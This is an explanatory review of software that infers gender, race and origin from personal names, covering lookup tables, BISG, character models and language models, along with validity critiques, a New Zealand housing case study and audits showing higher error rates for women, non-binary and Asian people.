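# Inferring Gender, Ethnicity and Origin from Personal Names: Validity and Ethical Risks

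## How software guesses gender, race and origin from a name

Name-based inference means guessing a demographic attribute, such as gender, race, religion or national origin, from a person's written name, alone or with other data such as an address. A program receives "Adam" and returns "male", or receives "Smith" and returns "non-Hispanic White". *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) describes the practice as widespread in academic social science and in private industry, where companies use it for market research and app development. Scholars have used it to study racial disparities in lending, policing, eviction and voter turnout. Health insurers use it to look for gaps in care, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, has used it to check whether lenders discriminate.

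The narrower term "imputation" applies when the guesses are used only to fill in missing data for describing groups. The same software can also sort individuals, for instance to decide who receives an advertisement for a gendered product.

People use software to guess demographic attributes from names because almost every record includes a name, but few include those attributes. Newspaper archives, publication databases and collections of social media posts name people but usually don't give their race or sex. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (CFPB, 2014) explains that American car lenders, and most other lenders outside the mortgage business, are generally not allowed to ask for this information. Even when forms do ask, some people don't answer. RAND, a US research organisation that imputes race for the federal health insurance marketplaces,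 reports that about a third of applicants leave the race and Hispanic ethnicity questions blank.

### Why names carry demographic information

Names are linked to gender and race only by social convention. The people who choose names, mostly parents, tend to pick ones that others in their community already associate with girls or boys, or with a religion, an ethnic group or a class. Enough parents do this to produce what Lockhart and colleagues call an "imperfect cultural consensus" about each name, which name-based inference tools measure.

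First names usually indicate gender in the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that for most first names, at least 95% of bearers are of one sex. A few common names, including Harley, Emerson and Quinn, split almost evenly, according to the Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Surnames indicate some racial and ethnic groups more reliably than others. Some 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic in 2020, and ten surnames cover 14.2% of all Hispanic residents, which the Bureau's senior geographer attributes to the surnames' origin in one language. Black and White Americans share many surnames, a legacy of slavery. In the 2000 Census, 73% of people named Smith were non-Hispanic White.

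What a name indicates about a person depends on local custom. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews anthropological and linguistic research on naming. Most societies give boys and girls different names. South Indian names often indicate caste. An Icelandic surname such as Gunnarsdóttir records the first name of the bearer's father rather than a family line. The Chuukese people of Micronesia traditionally give every child a unique name, so a tool that relies on counting repeated names would not work for them. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany and the United States.

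The gender associated with a given name can also change over decades, and gender-neutral names are becoming more common in the United States and Israel. People change their own names on marriage, adoption, migration or gender transition. When a woman takes her husband's surname, it may suggest his ancestry instead of hers, and a database normally holds only her current name. Some Chinese professionals adopt a Western name for work. Colonial and settler governments forced Western names on Indigenous people in the United States, Canada and Australia, so a surname there can reflect who held power over a family rather than where the family came from.

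### Frequency tables

The simplest tool is a lookup table. Its developer starts with records that contain both a name and the attribute to be guessed, such as the US Social Security Administration's lists of baby names by sex, and counts how many people with each name belong to each group. The people in those records are the reference population, and the people the tool is later used on are the target population.

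Lockhart and colleagues illustrate the method with the name Leslie. If 77% of recorded Leslies are women, the table assigns every new Leslie a 0.77 probability of being a woman. Many users then turn the probability into a hard label, a single category for each person, usually the most probable one. Labelling every Leslie a woman is wrong for 23% of them, but no other rule does better on the name alone. Labelling them all men would be wrong 77% of the time, and assigning labels at random in a 77 to 23 ratio would be wrong about 35% of the time. A user who needs only a total can keep the probabilities instead of assigning labels and count 100 Leslies as 77 women, which gives the right total if the new Leslies resemble the recorded ones.

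Commercial services refine this lookup. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) describes five services. The popular genderize.io held about 216,000 names at the time, gathered from social networks in 79 countries. It returns "male", "female" or nothing, with the probability and the number of records behind it. Users can add a country code, for example to look up Andrea among Italians. NamSor also takes the surname and uses it to estimate the origin of the full name before assigning a gender. The free package gender-guesser uses a smaller list of about 45,000 names that native speakers checked by hand, and it can return intermediate answers such as "mostly female".

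Most such services let the user set a confidence threshold, the minimum probability a guess needs to be kept. Leslie, for example, might be labelled a woman at a threshold of 0.7 but get no label at 0.8. A higher threshold usually raises conditional accuracy, the share of assigned labels that are correct, but lowers coverage, the share of names that get a usable label. Each number is therefore hard to interpret without the other. For this reason, Santamaría and Mihaljević count wrong labels and absent labels as separate kinds of failure. They also tuned each service more than once, for example to leave as few names as possible wrong or unlabelled while keeping the share of wrong labels under 5%.

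Name tables are also incomplete, because the Census Bureau publishes only names with at least 100 bearers. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, count 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names in the 2020 Census files. Each file covers about 90% of the population, so about one in ten Americans has a surname that isn't listed.

### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

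A surname such as Smith separates Black from White Americans poorly, so Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines surname with place of residence to estimate probabilities of race. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, developed it for health plans that wanted to address disparities among their members but did not know their race, and checked it against the records of 1.9 million enrollees. It has since become the standard method in the United States. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces its spread from health research to lending enforcement and now to draft rules for insurers.

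The method is one application of Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The vertical bar means "given" and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(race | surname), taken from the Census surname table, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the racial group. P(place | race), taken from Census population counts, is the share of that group's members nationwide who live in that place. The program multiplies the two for every group and divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to one.

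Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a certain district is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its White residents. Multiplying the surname and district figures gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White. Dividing 0.00012 by the sum of the two, 0.00018, gives a two-thirds probability that a person with that surname who lives in the district is Black. The probability from the surname alone was 40%, so adding the address changes the better guess from White to Black.

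P(place | race) is the share of a racial group that lives in the district, not the group's share of the district's population. If the invented country had 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, the district would have 12,000 Black and 20,000 White residents. Most of its residents would be White, but the formula would still return a two-thirds probability that the person is Black. The probability is this high because Black residents make up 37.5% of the district but about 17% of the country.

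Before applying the formula, the CFPB's published procedure strips titles and suffixes such as "JR" from the surname and looks it up in the Census list. For a compound surname such as Smith-Jones, it tries Smith first and Jones only if Smith is missing. It then matches the address to a census block group, a small neighbourhood unit, or to the five-digit postal code if the address is less precise. Finally, it computes probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories.

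The CFPB dropped people with unlisted surnames from the analysis. More often, according to Dasanaike and Imai, the software substitutes the racial make-up of the whole country for the missing surname entry. The surname then cancels out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on the neighbourhood. Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, gives Ng'ethe and Jurczewsky as examples of names missing from the files. With this substitution, two neighbours with those surnames would receive identical probabilities.

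BISG is exact only if surname and place are independent given race. In an example from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), once we know that a person is White, learning that the surname is Smith must not help us predict where the person lives. This assumption fails in practice. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname often live near one another. Dasanaike and Imai give the example of Asian Americans, whom BISG treats as a single category even though Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese families have different surnames and tend to cluster in different places. A Vietnamese surname is therefore far more common in a Vietnamese neighbourhood than the number of Asian residents would predict. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tested the assumption by running BISG on registered voters in Florida and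 North Carolina, with every input computed from those same voters, so that any remaining error had to come from the assumption.

A common extension, BIFSG, multiplies by a third term, P(first name | race). This helps most with Black Americans, whose first names are often more distinctive than their surnames. It also requires the stronger assumption that first name, surname and place are mutually independent given race. Until recently, first-name data were limited. The list in Tzioumis (2018), *Demographic aspects of first names*, contained 4,250 names, taken only from mortgage applicants. The Census files of April 2026 were the first to give official national counts of first names by race.

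### Sequence models trained on voter files

A third kind of tool learns from the spelling of names, so it can label a name that no table lists. This is useful because many surnames are rare. An earlier Census count that Li cites found 3.9 million surnames that appeared only once. There is no reason to prefer a spelling model for a listed surname, since the table already contains the actual shares.

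The training data usually come from voter registration, because some southern states record voters' self-reported race. In *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018) used Florida's 2017 voter file, with about 13 million people, to build the widely used package ethnicolr. Their program splits each name into overlapping pairs of letters, so that Smith becomes Sm, mi, it and th, and turns each pair into a list of 32 numbers. A neural network processes the pairs in order, keeping a running summary of the letters so far. It then outputs a probability for each of four groups: Asian, Hispanic, non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic White. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the voters' recorded race and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, so the network learns which endings and letter combinations matter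 without being given rules.

Li's package pyethnicity works the same way, but it uses single letters instead of pairs, and its network processes the name in both directions. Li also discarded records until every group was the same size, because a network trained on mostly White voters can score well by predicting "White" most of the time. The package then adds location with the same multiplication that BISG uses.

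Sood and Laohaprapanon acknowledge that Black and Hispanic residents are especially likely to be missing from the voter rolls and that names in Florida may not follow the patterns of other states. Li addressed the geographic limit by buying records from all 50 states, but the race labels are weaker because most states do not ask voters their race. At most 16% of Li's roughly 158 million records carry a self-reported race. For the others, race comes from the data vendor's ethnicity field, with "German" or "Irish" converted to White.

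Dasanaike and Imai combine spelling with BISG. They use a text-embedding model, a network that converts a string into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to names with shared linguistic roots. They then train a second network on the surnames in the Census table to predict racial shares from those numbers. For an unlisted surname, the predicted shares replace the national average in the BISG formula. One version converts the first, middle and last names together, so a combination of names can provide more information than the names taken separately, a possibility that BIFSG's assumptions exclude.

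### Large language models

General-purpose chatbots can also classify names, without a table or labelled examples. Dasanaike (2026) tested 35 models this way in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. Dasanaike told each model that it was an expert in American onomastics, the study of names, gave it a full name and a county, and asked for exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. Dasanaike attributes the models' success to training text that places full names next to ethnic, religious and national descriptions of the people who bear them. The models kept their advantage over BISG on voter files from Alabama and South Carolina, which are never posted publicly, and their accuracy also held for synthetic names that appear in no file. This suggests that the models had not simply memorised voter files from the web.

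Users can change the categories at will because they are just words in the request. Dasanaike asked for religious sect in Lebanon and caste in India, where BISG cannot run because it lacks the necessary tables. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, paid only about $28 in fees to classify roughly 40,000 names with each of two commercial models. The need to assemble records once limited who could infer ethnicity or religion at scale, but that limit has largely gone.

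Language models differ from other tools in two ways. The commercial ones rarely return probabilities, so the user gets a label with little indication of how uncertain it is. They also sometimes return no label, either because the model refuses to classify people by race or because it answers "Unknown". In a sample of North Carolina voters drawn by Pipal and colleagues, the share of names labelled ranged from about half for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Chinese names that these two models labelled were on average less ambiguous than the full set, so Pipal and colleagues compared the models to classifiers with an internal confidence threshold. Users cannot set this threshold to a number, but they can shift it by rewording the request. In the trials, every wording that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the names that were labelled.

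### Reference and target populations

All four kinds of tool base their guesses on the people in their reference data, who are almost never the people whose names users want to classify. This is partly because users infer an attribute when their own data lack it, while the reference data must contain it. The two groups also tend to differ in make-up. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the American Sociological Association, whose members are 56% women overall, while women make up 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology.

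Suppose, for illustration, that the 77% figure for Leslie came from the association's full membership, and that the share of women named Leslie is the same in every section, as is the share of men. By Bayes' rule, a Leslie in the sex and gender section would then have a 93% probability of being a woman, and a Leslie in mathematical sociology only 56%. The table would give 77% for both, so it would understate the number of women in the first section and overstate it in the second, even though every entry is correct for the association as a whole.

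A researcher could correct the figure by supplying the true share of women in each section, but that share is usually what the researcher is using the tool to estimate.

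## What a name can and cannot measure

Even if a tool's reference population matched the target population perfectly, its user would still have to decide what the label "female" or "Chinese" stands for. This is a matter of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. For example, a bathroom scale is a good measure of weight but a poor measure of health, however precise it is.

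### The different things a label may stand for

Gautam and colleagues list four aspects of a social category that researchers often conflate: identity, socialisation, expression and perception. For gender, identity is the gender people report for themselves, socialisation is their upbringing as girls or boys, expression is how they present themselves, and perception is the gender others assign to them. The Social Security lists of baby names contain sex recorded at birth, which is distinct from all four.

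For most people all five coincide, so a lookup table usually gives an answer that is right in every sense. But suppose parents register a son as Daniel, who later transitions and takes the name Danielle. A table will label Danielle female, which matches her identity, her expression and probably the impression of anyone who reads her name, but not her recorded sex or her upbringing. If an old publication still lists her as Daniel, the table will match her recorded sex but not her identity. Other people choose names that fit neither label. In a survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one. A table might return 52% female for such a name, but that figure describes other people with the name and reveals almost nothing about this person.

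Labels of origin are even harder to define. Race usually refers to a group that people assign others to by appearance, though scholars dispute the definition. Ethnicity refers to shared culture and heritage, ancestry to where a person's forebears lived, nationality to citizenship, and residence to where the person lives now. A surname is most closely related to ancestry but reflects only part of it. Where surnames pass from father to child, a person's surname comes from only one of eight great-grandparents.

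Nationality and residence can change while a name stays the same, and they can also differ from each other. *Property transfers and tax residency* (2016), from New Zealand's land information agency, LINZ, gives the example of a New Zealand couple who have moved to Australia and are buying an investment property back home. Their names would not help anyone infer either their New Zealand nationality or the Australian tax residency they must declare.

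### The validity critique

Gautam and colleagues conclude, on grounds of both ethics and validity, that it is "simply unacceptable" to infer someone's identity from a name. Their validity argument has three main premises: that nobody can know the error without asking people, that the categories themselves are contested, and that researchers conflate different aspects of identity.

Gautam and colleagues point out that the only way to learn how often a tool gets identities wrong is to compare its guesses with how people identify themselves. The resulting error rate also transfers poorly to other populations. A rate measured on social scientists in the United States is little help to a company whose users live mostly in India. They therefore hold that results not checked against self-reports "should not be taken seriously".

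This is right as a claim about identity, and it rules out the common habit of quoting a tool's published accuracy as if it applied everywhere. But researchers can sometimes provide the evidence it demands. Someone with 50,000 names can ask a random thousand of those people about their gender, estimate the tool's errors in that population and correct the total. The correction depends on the response rate, since people who ignore the survey may differ from those who answer it. Researchers can't survey people who are dead or out of reach, and those are often the people for whom they rely on names.

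The premise also depends on which aspect the label stands for. A researcher studying how others perceive a name should ask those people rather than its bearer. Gautam and colleagues criticize several evaluations for testing tools against gender labels that annotators had assigned, but they add that such labels would be a good standard for a study of perception.

Categories are contested, and in some research different ways of defining race led to entirely different conclusions. Categories also vary between cultures, and American racial categories may be unintelligible elsewhere. These problems apply equally to a census form, since asking people their race does not settle how many categories the form should offer. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the problem lies in the categories as well as in the names.

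Inferring categories from names makes the problem of contested categories worse, because a lookup table can return only the categories in its reference data. A table built from records of girls and boys will mislabel a non-binary person or give no label at all. People filling in a form can often tick two boxes, write in their own answer or decline to respond. Contested categories are therefore a reason to prefer a flexible form to a name, but not a reason to think that only names are invalid.

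The third premise is the most damaging because it causes problems even when a tool makes no mistakes about the attribute in its reference data. Gautam and colleagues illustrate this with Mohammad (2020), an analysis of the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on the computer processing of human language. Mohammad used gender labels inferred from names to study trends in both authorship and citation. The labels stood for identity in the authorship analysis, where the question was how many authors were women, but for perception in the citation analysis, where the question was whether researchers treat an author differently when they take the author to be a woman.

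The two purposes can require opposite labels. An Italian man named Andrea belongs among the men in a count of authors, but an American who knows only his name may well take him for a woman when deciding whether to cite him. Adding a country code for Italy would correct his label for the count but make it wrong for studying how that American perceives him. Researchers in a small field have also often met the people they cite, in which case they don't infer gender from the name. Mohammad acknowledged that names "do not capture gender fluidity or contextual gender" and argued that this limitation should be weighed against the method's benefits. That caveat covers the mismatch between names and identity, but not the use of one label for both actual and perceived gender.

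The premises show that researchers must state which aspect a label stands for and check the label against the right people. They leave open whether names can help estimate how a population identifies. Justifying a blanket ban requires the ethical part of the argument, because whether an inference is valid is a separate question from whether anyone is entitled to make it.

Gautam and colleagues also draw on Weitman (1981), who argued that names are evidence about the people who give them, not the people who bear them, and about groups of name-givers rather than individuals. On this view, the names that immigrant parents choose can be good evidence of how far those parents want to assimilate, and researchers have used them that way, but they are weaker evidence of how the children will describe themselves thirty years later. In Weitman's data, which covered a century of first names in Israel's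 population registry, names with more than 100 bearers accounted for 91% of the people but under 3% of the names, so a study of Israelis and a study of Israeli names could use the same registry and describe almost entirely different things.

### Names as a measure of perception

A good reply to the critique, which Gautam and colleagues partly concede, is that for some questions researchers want to measure perception itself. When a decision-maker sees only a written name, any impression of the person's ethnicity has to come from that name. How the person identifies cannot affect the decision, because the decision-maker does not know it.

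Peng, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2020), in *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities*, examined 223,587 news stories from 288 American outlets, covering about 100,000 research papers, and checked whether each story named the paper's main authors. Every paper had already attracted coverage, which reduces the worry that some groups' papers were less newsworthy. The researchers used software to infer the ethnicity associated with each author's name. They argued that self-reported ethnicity would have been the wrong measure because a journalist looking at a paper usually has only the name to judge by.

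Journalists named authors 41.2% of the time. With controls for outlet, journal, topic, and the author's location and prestige, the rate was 4.3 to 6 percentage points lower for authors with East Asian or African names than for those with names of British origin. Gaps of 3.8 to 4.8 points remained among authors at American institutions, where time zones should matter less.

Even in this study, the label is only an indirect measure of perception. The software classified names by origin rather than by journalists' ratings, so Peng and colleagues assume that readers guess origins roughly as the software does. They cite research suggesting that people infer ethnicity from names fairly accurately, but list the possible mismatch as a limitation. A journalist who telephones an author can also hear how fluent the author's English is. Some authors with East Asian names may have been quoted less because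 they were less fluent, which would reflect where they grew up rather than how journalists perceived their names.

To get around this, Peng and colleagues looked at stories that credited an institution, such as "researchers at the University of Michigan", without naming anyone. Journalists more often named only the institution when an author in the United States had an East Asian or African name. This suggests that journalists' choices of wording play a part, though a journalist who could not interview an author might also fall back on the institution's name. The researchers say that their models cannot prove discrimination.

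Journal editors and reviewers are in a similar position to journalists. Peng (2022), in *Gender and Ethnic Disparities in Science Production and Dissemination*, applied the same idea to submissions at two life sciences journals. At the higher-ranked journal, Peng separately analysed the editor's initial decision, the peer reviews and the decision after review. A review scored 1 if it recommended accepting or revising the paper and 0 otherwise. Among the papers this journal accepted, those by authors with East Asian names other than Chinese had an average reviewer score of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for those by authors with British-origin names. This gap is consistent with editors demanding stronger reviews before accepting papers by authors with these East Asian names, but the papers may also have differed in ways that reviewers' scores miss.

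A name and a workplace can each affect an editor, so studies need to separate their effects. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) reports that, among 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances*, the disadvantage extended to researchers with Chinese-sounding names who worked in the West. A University of Vermont press release, apparently about the same study, blurs the distinction by comparing a group defined by origin, authors "originally from China", with one defined by workplace, authors based in the United States or Canada.

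A count of how many authors are women depends on the authors' own gender, not on what readers infer from their names. The difference is clearest for names that readers cannot associate with a gender. Many Chinese names, for example, lose their gender associations when written in the Latin alphabet. In a study of whether reviewers favour men, "unknown" may be the correct label for such a name, because the reviewer did not know the author's gender either. In a count of women, the same label is a failure, because it leaves out someone who may be a woman, a man or neither.

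### What else a name suggests to a reader

People infer more than race or gender from a name. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and 21 last names, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. These ratings varied widely even among names that people associated with the same race and gender. A name may also suggest class. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Kevin, which Germans associate with low socioeconomic status.

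This complicates the claim that names measure perceived race. If employers reply less often to applicants whose names they read as both Black and working-class, the lower reply rate could reflect race, class or both. The names have good construct validity as a measure of perceived race, but the researcher still cannot attribute the employers' reaction to race alone. Elder and Hayes repeated an earlier political science experiment and showed that this problem arises in practice. They propose two ways of choosing names that signal race while varying little in other respects. Experimenters who invent applicants can use these methods, but researchers who study real authors cannot choose the names.

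Perception also depends on the reader. Americans and Germans associate the name Jan with different genders, so a rating by Americans measures how Americans read it. The raters are the reference population for a database of rated names, and they may not match the target population, just as the babies counted in a table of baby names may not.

### Chinese surnames and foreign house buyers in Auckland

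In its 2015 analysis of house sales, the New Zealand Labour Party made a plausible inference about buyers' ethnicity and then based a second inference on it. The party, then in opposition, wanted to show that foreign investors were driving up house prices in Auckland. New Zealand had no register of foreign buyers, so Labour used leaked sales records from the city's largest estate agency. It inferred that buyers with certain surnames were ethnically Chinese, and then that many of these buyers lived overseas.

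The records covered 3,922 sales from February to April 2015, according to Rotherham's *Barfoot & Thompson sacks employee over house sales leak*. Press reports put the agency's share of the Auckland market at 45%. Labour's analyst, Rob Salmond, assigned each surname a probability of being Chinese. In Scoop's *Lisa Owen interviews Labour's housing spokesman Phil Twyford*, Twyford put this at about 95% for Wang and 40% for Lee. Adding these probabilities gives a total for the group, as with the 100 Leslies.

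Salmond reports in *House-buying patterns in Auckland* that buyers of Chinese ethnicity accounted for 39.5% of the sales and over 49% of those above NZ$1 million, while people of Chinese ethnicity made up 9% of Auckland's population. Twyford concluded that offshore Chinese investors might have bought as many as 30% of the houses.

Twyford also said that the method was about 95% accurate. According to RNZ's *Consultant defends homebuyer data* (2015), that figure came from earlier work in which Salmond estimated the ethnicity of 3.2 million people on the electoral roll from their first, middle and last names and their addresses, then checked the estimates against about 3,500 people. The house sales data included only last names, so the 95% figure applies to a method that had more information to use. The accuracy was also measured on New Zealand voters, who are a poor reference population for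 investors living in China.

The first inference was still probably sound. In StatsChat's *What's in a name?* (2015), the University of Auckland biostatistician Thomas Lumley accepts that surnames can give a good estimate of the overall Chinese share. Most people named Xu are Chinese, most people named Smith are not, and a fairly predictable proportion of people named Lee are. An unusual clientele could not explain the whole excess either. Even if this one agency had served every Chinese buyer in Auckland, they would have made up about 18% of all buyers (39.5% of 45%), twice their share of the population. Lumley puts this minimum at more than 20%, which is slightly too high, but his argument holds.

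Suppose, then, that the first step was perfect, and that exactly 39.5% of the buyers had ticked a box marked "Chinese". The figure that Labour wanted was

share of sales to overseas Chinese buyers = share of sales to Chinese buyers × proportion of those buyers who live overseas

The surnames give the share of buyers who were Chinese, 39.5%, but not how many of those buyers lived overseas. A Wang who has lived in Auckland for twenty years and a Wang who lives in Shanghai have the same surname. Chinese buyers living overseas could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 39.5% of all buyers. Twyford's 30% requires about three-quarters of the Chinese buyers to have lived overseas. Hickey, in *Labour releases leaked data from Auckland real estate firm*, quotes the head of the agency as guessing that Asian non-residents made 5 to 8% of purchases, which implies that at most a fifth of the Chinese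 buyers lived overseas. A better surname model could not have shown which estimate was closer.

Data journalist Keith Ng argues in *Twyford's offshore buyer claims made up* (2015) that Labour got the 30% by taking the 39.5% of sales, subtracting the 9% that matched the resident Chinese population, and attributing the rest to people overseas. That inference holds only if every ethnic group in Auckland buys houses in proportion to its size. Ng pointed out that 39.5% of all sales in the city that quarter would be about 3,500 houses, so fewer than 3% of Auckland's roughly 126,000 Chinese residents would have had to buy one. StatsChat suggests they might have bought more than others because recent migrants need somewhere to live and some Chinese New Zealanders may save more or prefer property to shares.

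Salmond replied that this was possible but implausible. Indian Aucklanders made up 8% of the population, and their numbers were growing even faster, yet they bought only 8.6% of the houses. If all the Chinese buyers were residents, they would have been buying at about four times the Indian rate, even though only 5% of the city's high earners were Chinese. This was Labour's best argument, and it weakens the recent-migration explanation, but it does not address differences in savings or in attitudes to property. Ng adds that New Zealand's immigration rules favour people who bring capital, so income is a poor guide to what a migrant can afford. The comparison might persuade someone that some of the buyers lived overseas, but it cannot be used to estimate how many.

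Salmond conceded that the surnames did not prove where any individual lived, and compared the analysis to an opinion poll, which also proves nothing about individuals. The comparison does not hold because pollsters ask their respondents the question they want answered, whereas Labour did not observe any buyer's residence. In a medical study, Lumley wrote in reply to a reader, researchers "would have measured residency, not just imputed it from ethnicity". Using "Chinese" to mean "foreign" also misses foreigners who are not Chinese. Lumley noted that the measure counts his next-door neighbours as foreign and leaves out the film director James Cameron.

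A reader commenting on Public Address' *Identification strategy* suggested that Labour could have tested the second step by running the same surname analysis in a New Zealand city with no housing boom, to see how readily resident Chinese New Zealanders bought property there. Labour would still have needed to allow for the larger number of new migrants in Auckland, and the reader thought a register of foreign buyers would be better.

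The government began collecting buyers' tax residency in October 2015. For April to June 2016, LINZ recorded 16,494 property transfers in Auckland. About 5% of them (900) had at least one buyer who was an overseas tax resident, and 495 involved tax residents of China. LINZ estimates that about half of all transfers are home sales, so if all 495 were sales, tax residents of China would have accounted for about 6% of sales. By early 2018, people without New Zealand citizenship or a resident visa were receiving 7.3% of Auckland home transfers, and 18.7% in the expensive central area of Waitematā, according to RNZ's *How many NZ homes are being snapped up by overseas buyers?* (2018).

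These figures show that overseas buyers were active in the market and that the official citywide shares were far below 30%. They cannot establish what happened in early 2015, because they come from later years, the new rules may have deterred some buyers, and companies and trusts can conceal who owns a house.

The analysis hurt people whom it had probably classified correctly. RNZ's *Labour property claims 'shonky'* (2015) reported that the New Zealand Chinese Association was concerned that Labour was picking on Chinese people. Most of the buyers Labour counted as Chinese presumably were Chinese, so fewer labelling errors would not have helped those who lived in Auckland and were now suspected of being foreign speculators. Ng said in Keall's *With one eye on NZ First voters, Ardern avoids apology* (2017) that the analysis had "dragged Chinese New Zealanders into the firing line". RNZ's *Twyford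 'regrets' Chinese NZers felt unfairly targeted by 2015 survey* (2018) reported that Twyford, by then housing minister, told a Chinese-language website in 2018 that he regretted that Chinese New Zealanders had felt unfairly targeted, but maintained that he had been trying to raise the issue of Chinese money in the housing market.

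## How often the guesses are wrong, and for whom

Many tests of name-based inference compare a tool's labels with labels that other people assigned from photographs, web pages or the names themselves. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) reports that Genderize labelled 96.6% of a large set of cancer researchers correctly, and that Gender API, another commercial service, labelled 96.1% correctly. But the "correct" labels came partly from an automatic mapping of first names to genders, so the test partly measured whether two lists of names agree. Two other studies checked the tools against people's own answers, the standard that Gautam and colleagues demand.

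### A survey of 19,924 scholars

Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had recently published in sociology, economics and communication journals and asked for their gender, race and other characteristics. The gender question offered "man", "woman", "non-binary" and a write-in box, and a separate question asked whether the person was transgender. The researchers ran the published names of the 19,924 people who took part through four gender tools and four race tools, then compared the labels with the answers. They left out any name that a tool failed to label, so their figures are error rates among labelled names.

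Genderize.io, the most popular of the gender tools, assigned the wrong gender to 4.6% of the scholars. The most accurate of the four tools was wrong for 4.4%. Genderize.io was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which, given its overall rate, implies errors for about 2% of men and 6 to 7% of women. It was wrong for all 139 non-binary scholars because it has no label for them. They made up less than 1% of the sample but about a sixth of the errors.

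The tool also misgendered 57% of transgender scholars, mainly because many of them were non-binary. Of those it misgendered, 92% were non-binary. The published figures imply that it misgendered about one in ten of the transgender scholars who were men or women, though that is only four or five people. This rate may be so much lower because many people take a new first name when they transition.

Error rates for both men and women were highest among some groups of Asian scholars. Genderize.io misgendered 13% of Chinese men and 43% of Chinese women, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Women made up 88% of the Vietnamese scholars it misgendered, but only 46% of the Japanese scholars. A researcher who applied one correction for a general tendency to misgender women would therefore correct too little for one group and too much for another.

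The race tools did worse, with overall accuracy ranging from 47% to 86%. About seven in ten respondents were White, so a program that labelled everybody White would have scored about 70%, well above the weakest tool. Even the best tool, predictrace, misclassified between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, but fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars. Chinese and Vietnamese names were therefore good evidence of race for these tools, even though they were poor evidence of gender.

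These race figures overstate the tools' accuracy because Lockhart and colleagues used a generous scoring rule. Predictrace makes one guess from the first name and another from the surname, and the researchers counted the result as correct if either guess matched any box the person had ticked. If the package classified a first name as Black and a surname as White, the result counted as correct whether the person was Black or White. An employer or researcher who needs one label per person would see more errors.

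Errors also varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars. The paper is inconsistent about the direction for Black scholars. According to one passage, the tool more often recognised those with a parent who holds a PhD, but according to another, it more often recognised those whose parents did not attend college. Either way, no single adjustment for parental education would work for both groups. Among people who were not transgender, those with disabilities were misgendered 60% more often than those without, and the reason could not be determined from the survey.

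Only 14% of the people contacted took part. The low response rate matters most for the overall error rates, which depend on the mix of people in the sample. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to generalize better to other samples. They also repeated the gender analysis with a confidence threshold of 99% and still found large differences between groups.

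### Marathon runners from 137 countries

A test on a very different population supports that expectation. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial services on the names of 11,999 runners, the fastest women and men from each of the 2025 marathons in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The published race results list each runner's name, nationality and self-reported gender. Everyone in the sample had entered as a woman or a man, so the test could not measure errors for non-binary people.

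The table gives the results when the services received no information about nationality. "Total error" counts a missing label as an error, but almost every runner received a label.

| Tool | Total error, all runners | Total error, Europe | Total error, Asia | Women labelled male | Men labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Genderize.io | 8.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
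| Gender API | 8.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 4.7% |

NamSor made about as many mistakes for women as for men, so the gap between the sexes is not inevitable. But all three services did far worse on Asian runners than on Europeans. NamSor's error rate was 23% for Chinese runners and 30% for Singaporeans, though some countries in the data had as few as 20 runners. Chinese runners made up 17% of the sample and roughly five in six of NamSor's errors. Without them, its error rate fell to 1%.

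Genderize.io's total error for Chinese runners was 26%. The rates that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese women and men imply an average of about 28%, so runners and scholars, two quite different groups, had similar error rates. This suggests that Chinese surnames were not often mistaken for given names in the marathon data. For Shanghai, Tokyo and New York, the researchers treated the first word of each runner's name as the first name, but Chinese names normally begin with the surname. Frequent mistakes of this kind should have pushed the error rate for Chinese runners well above the rate for scholars.

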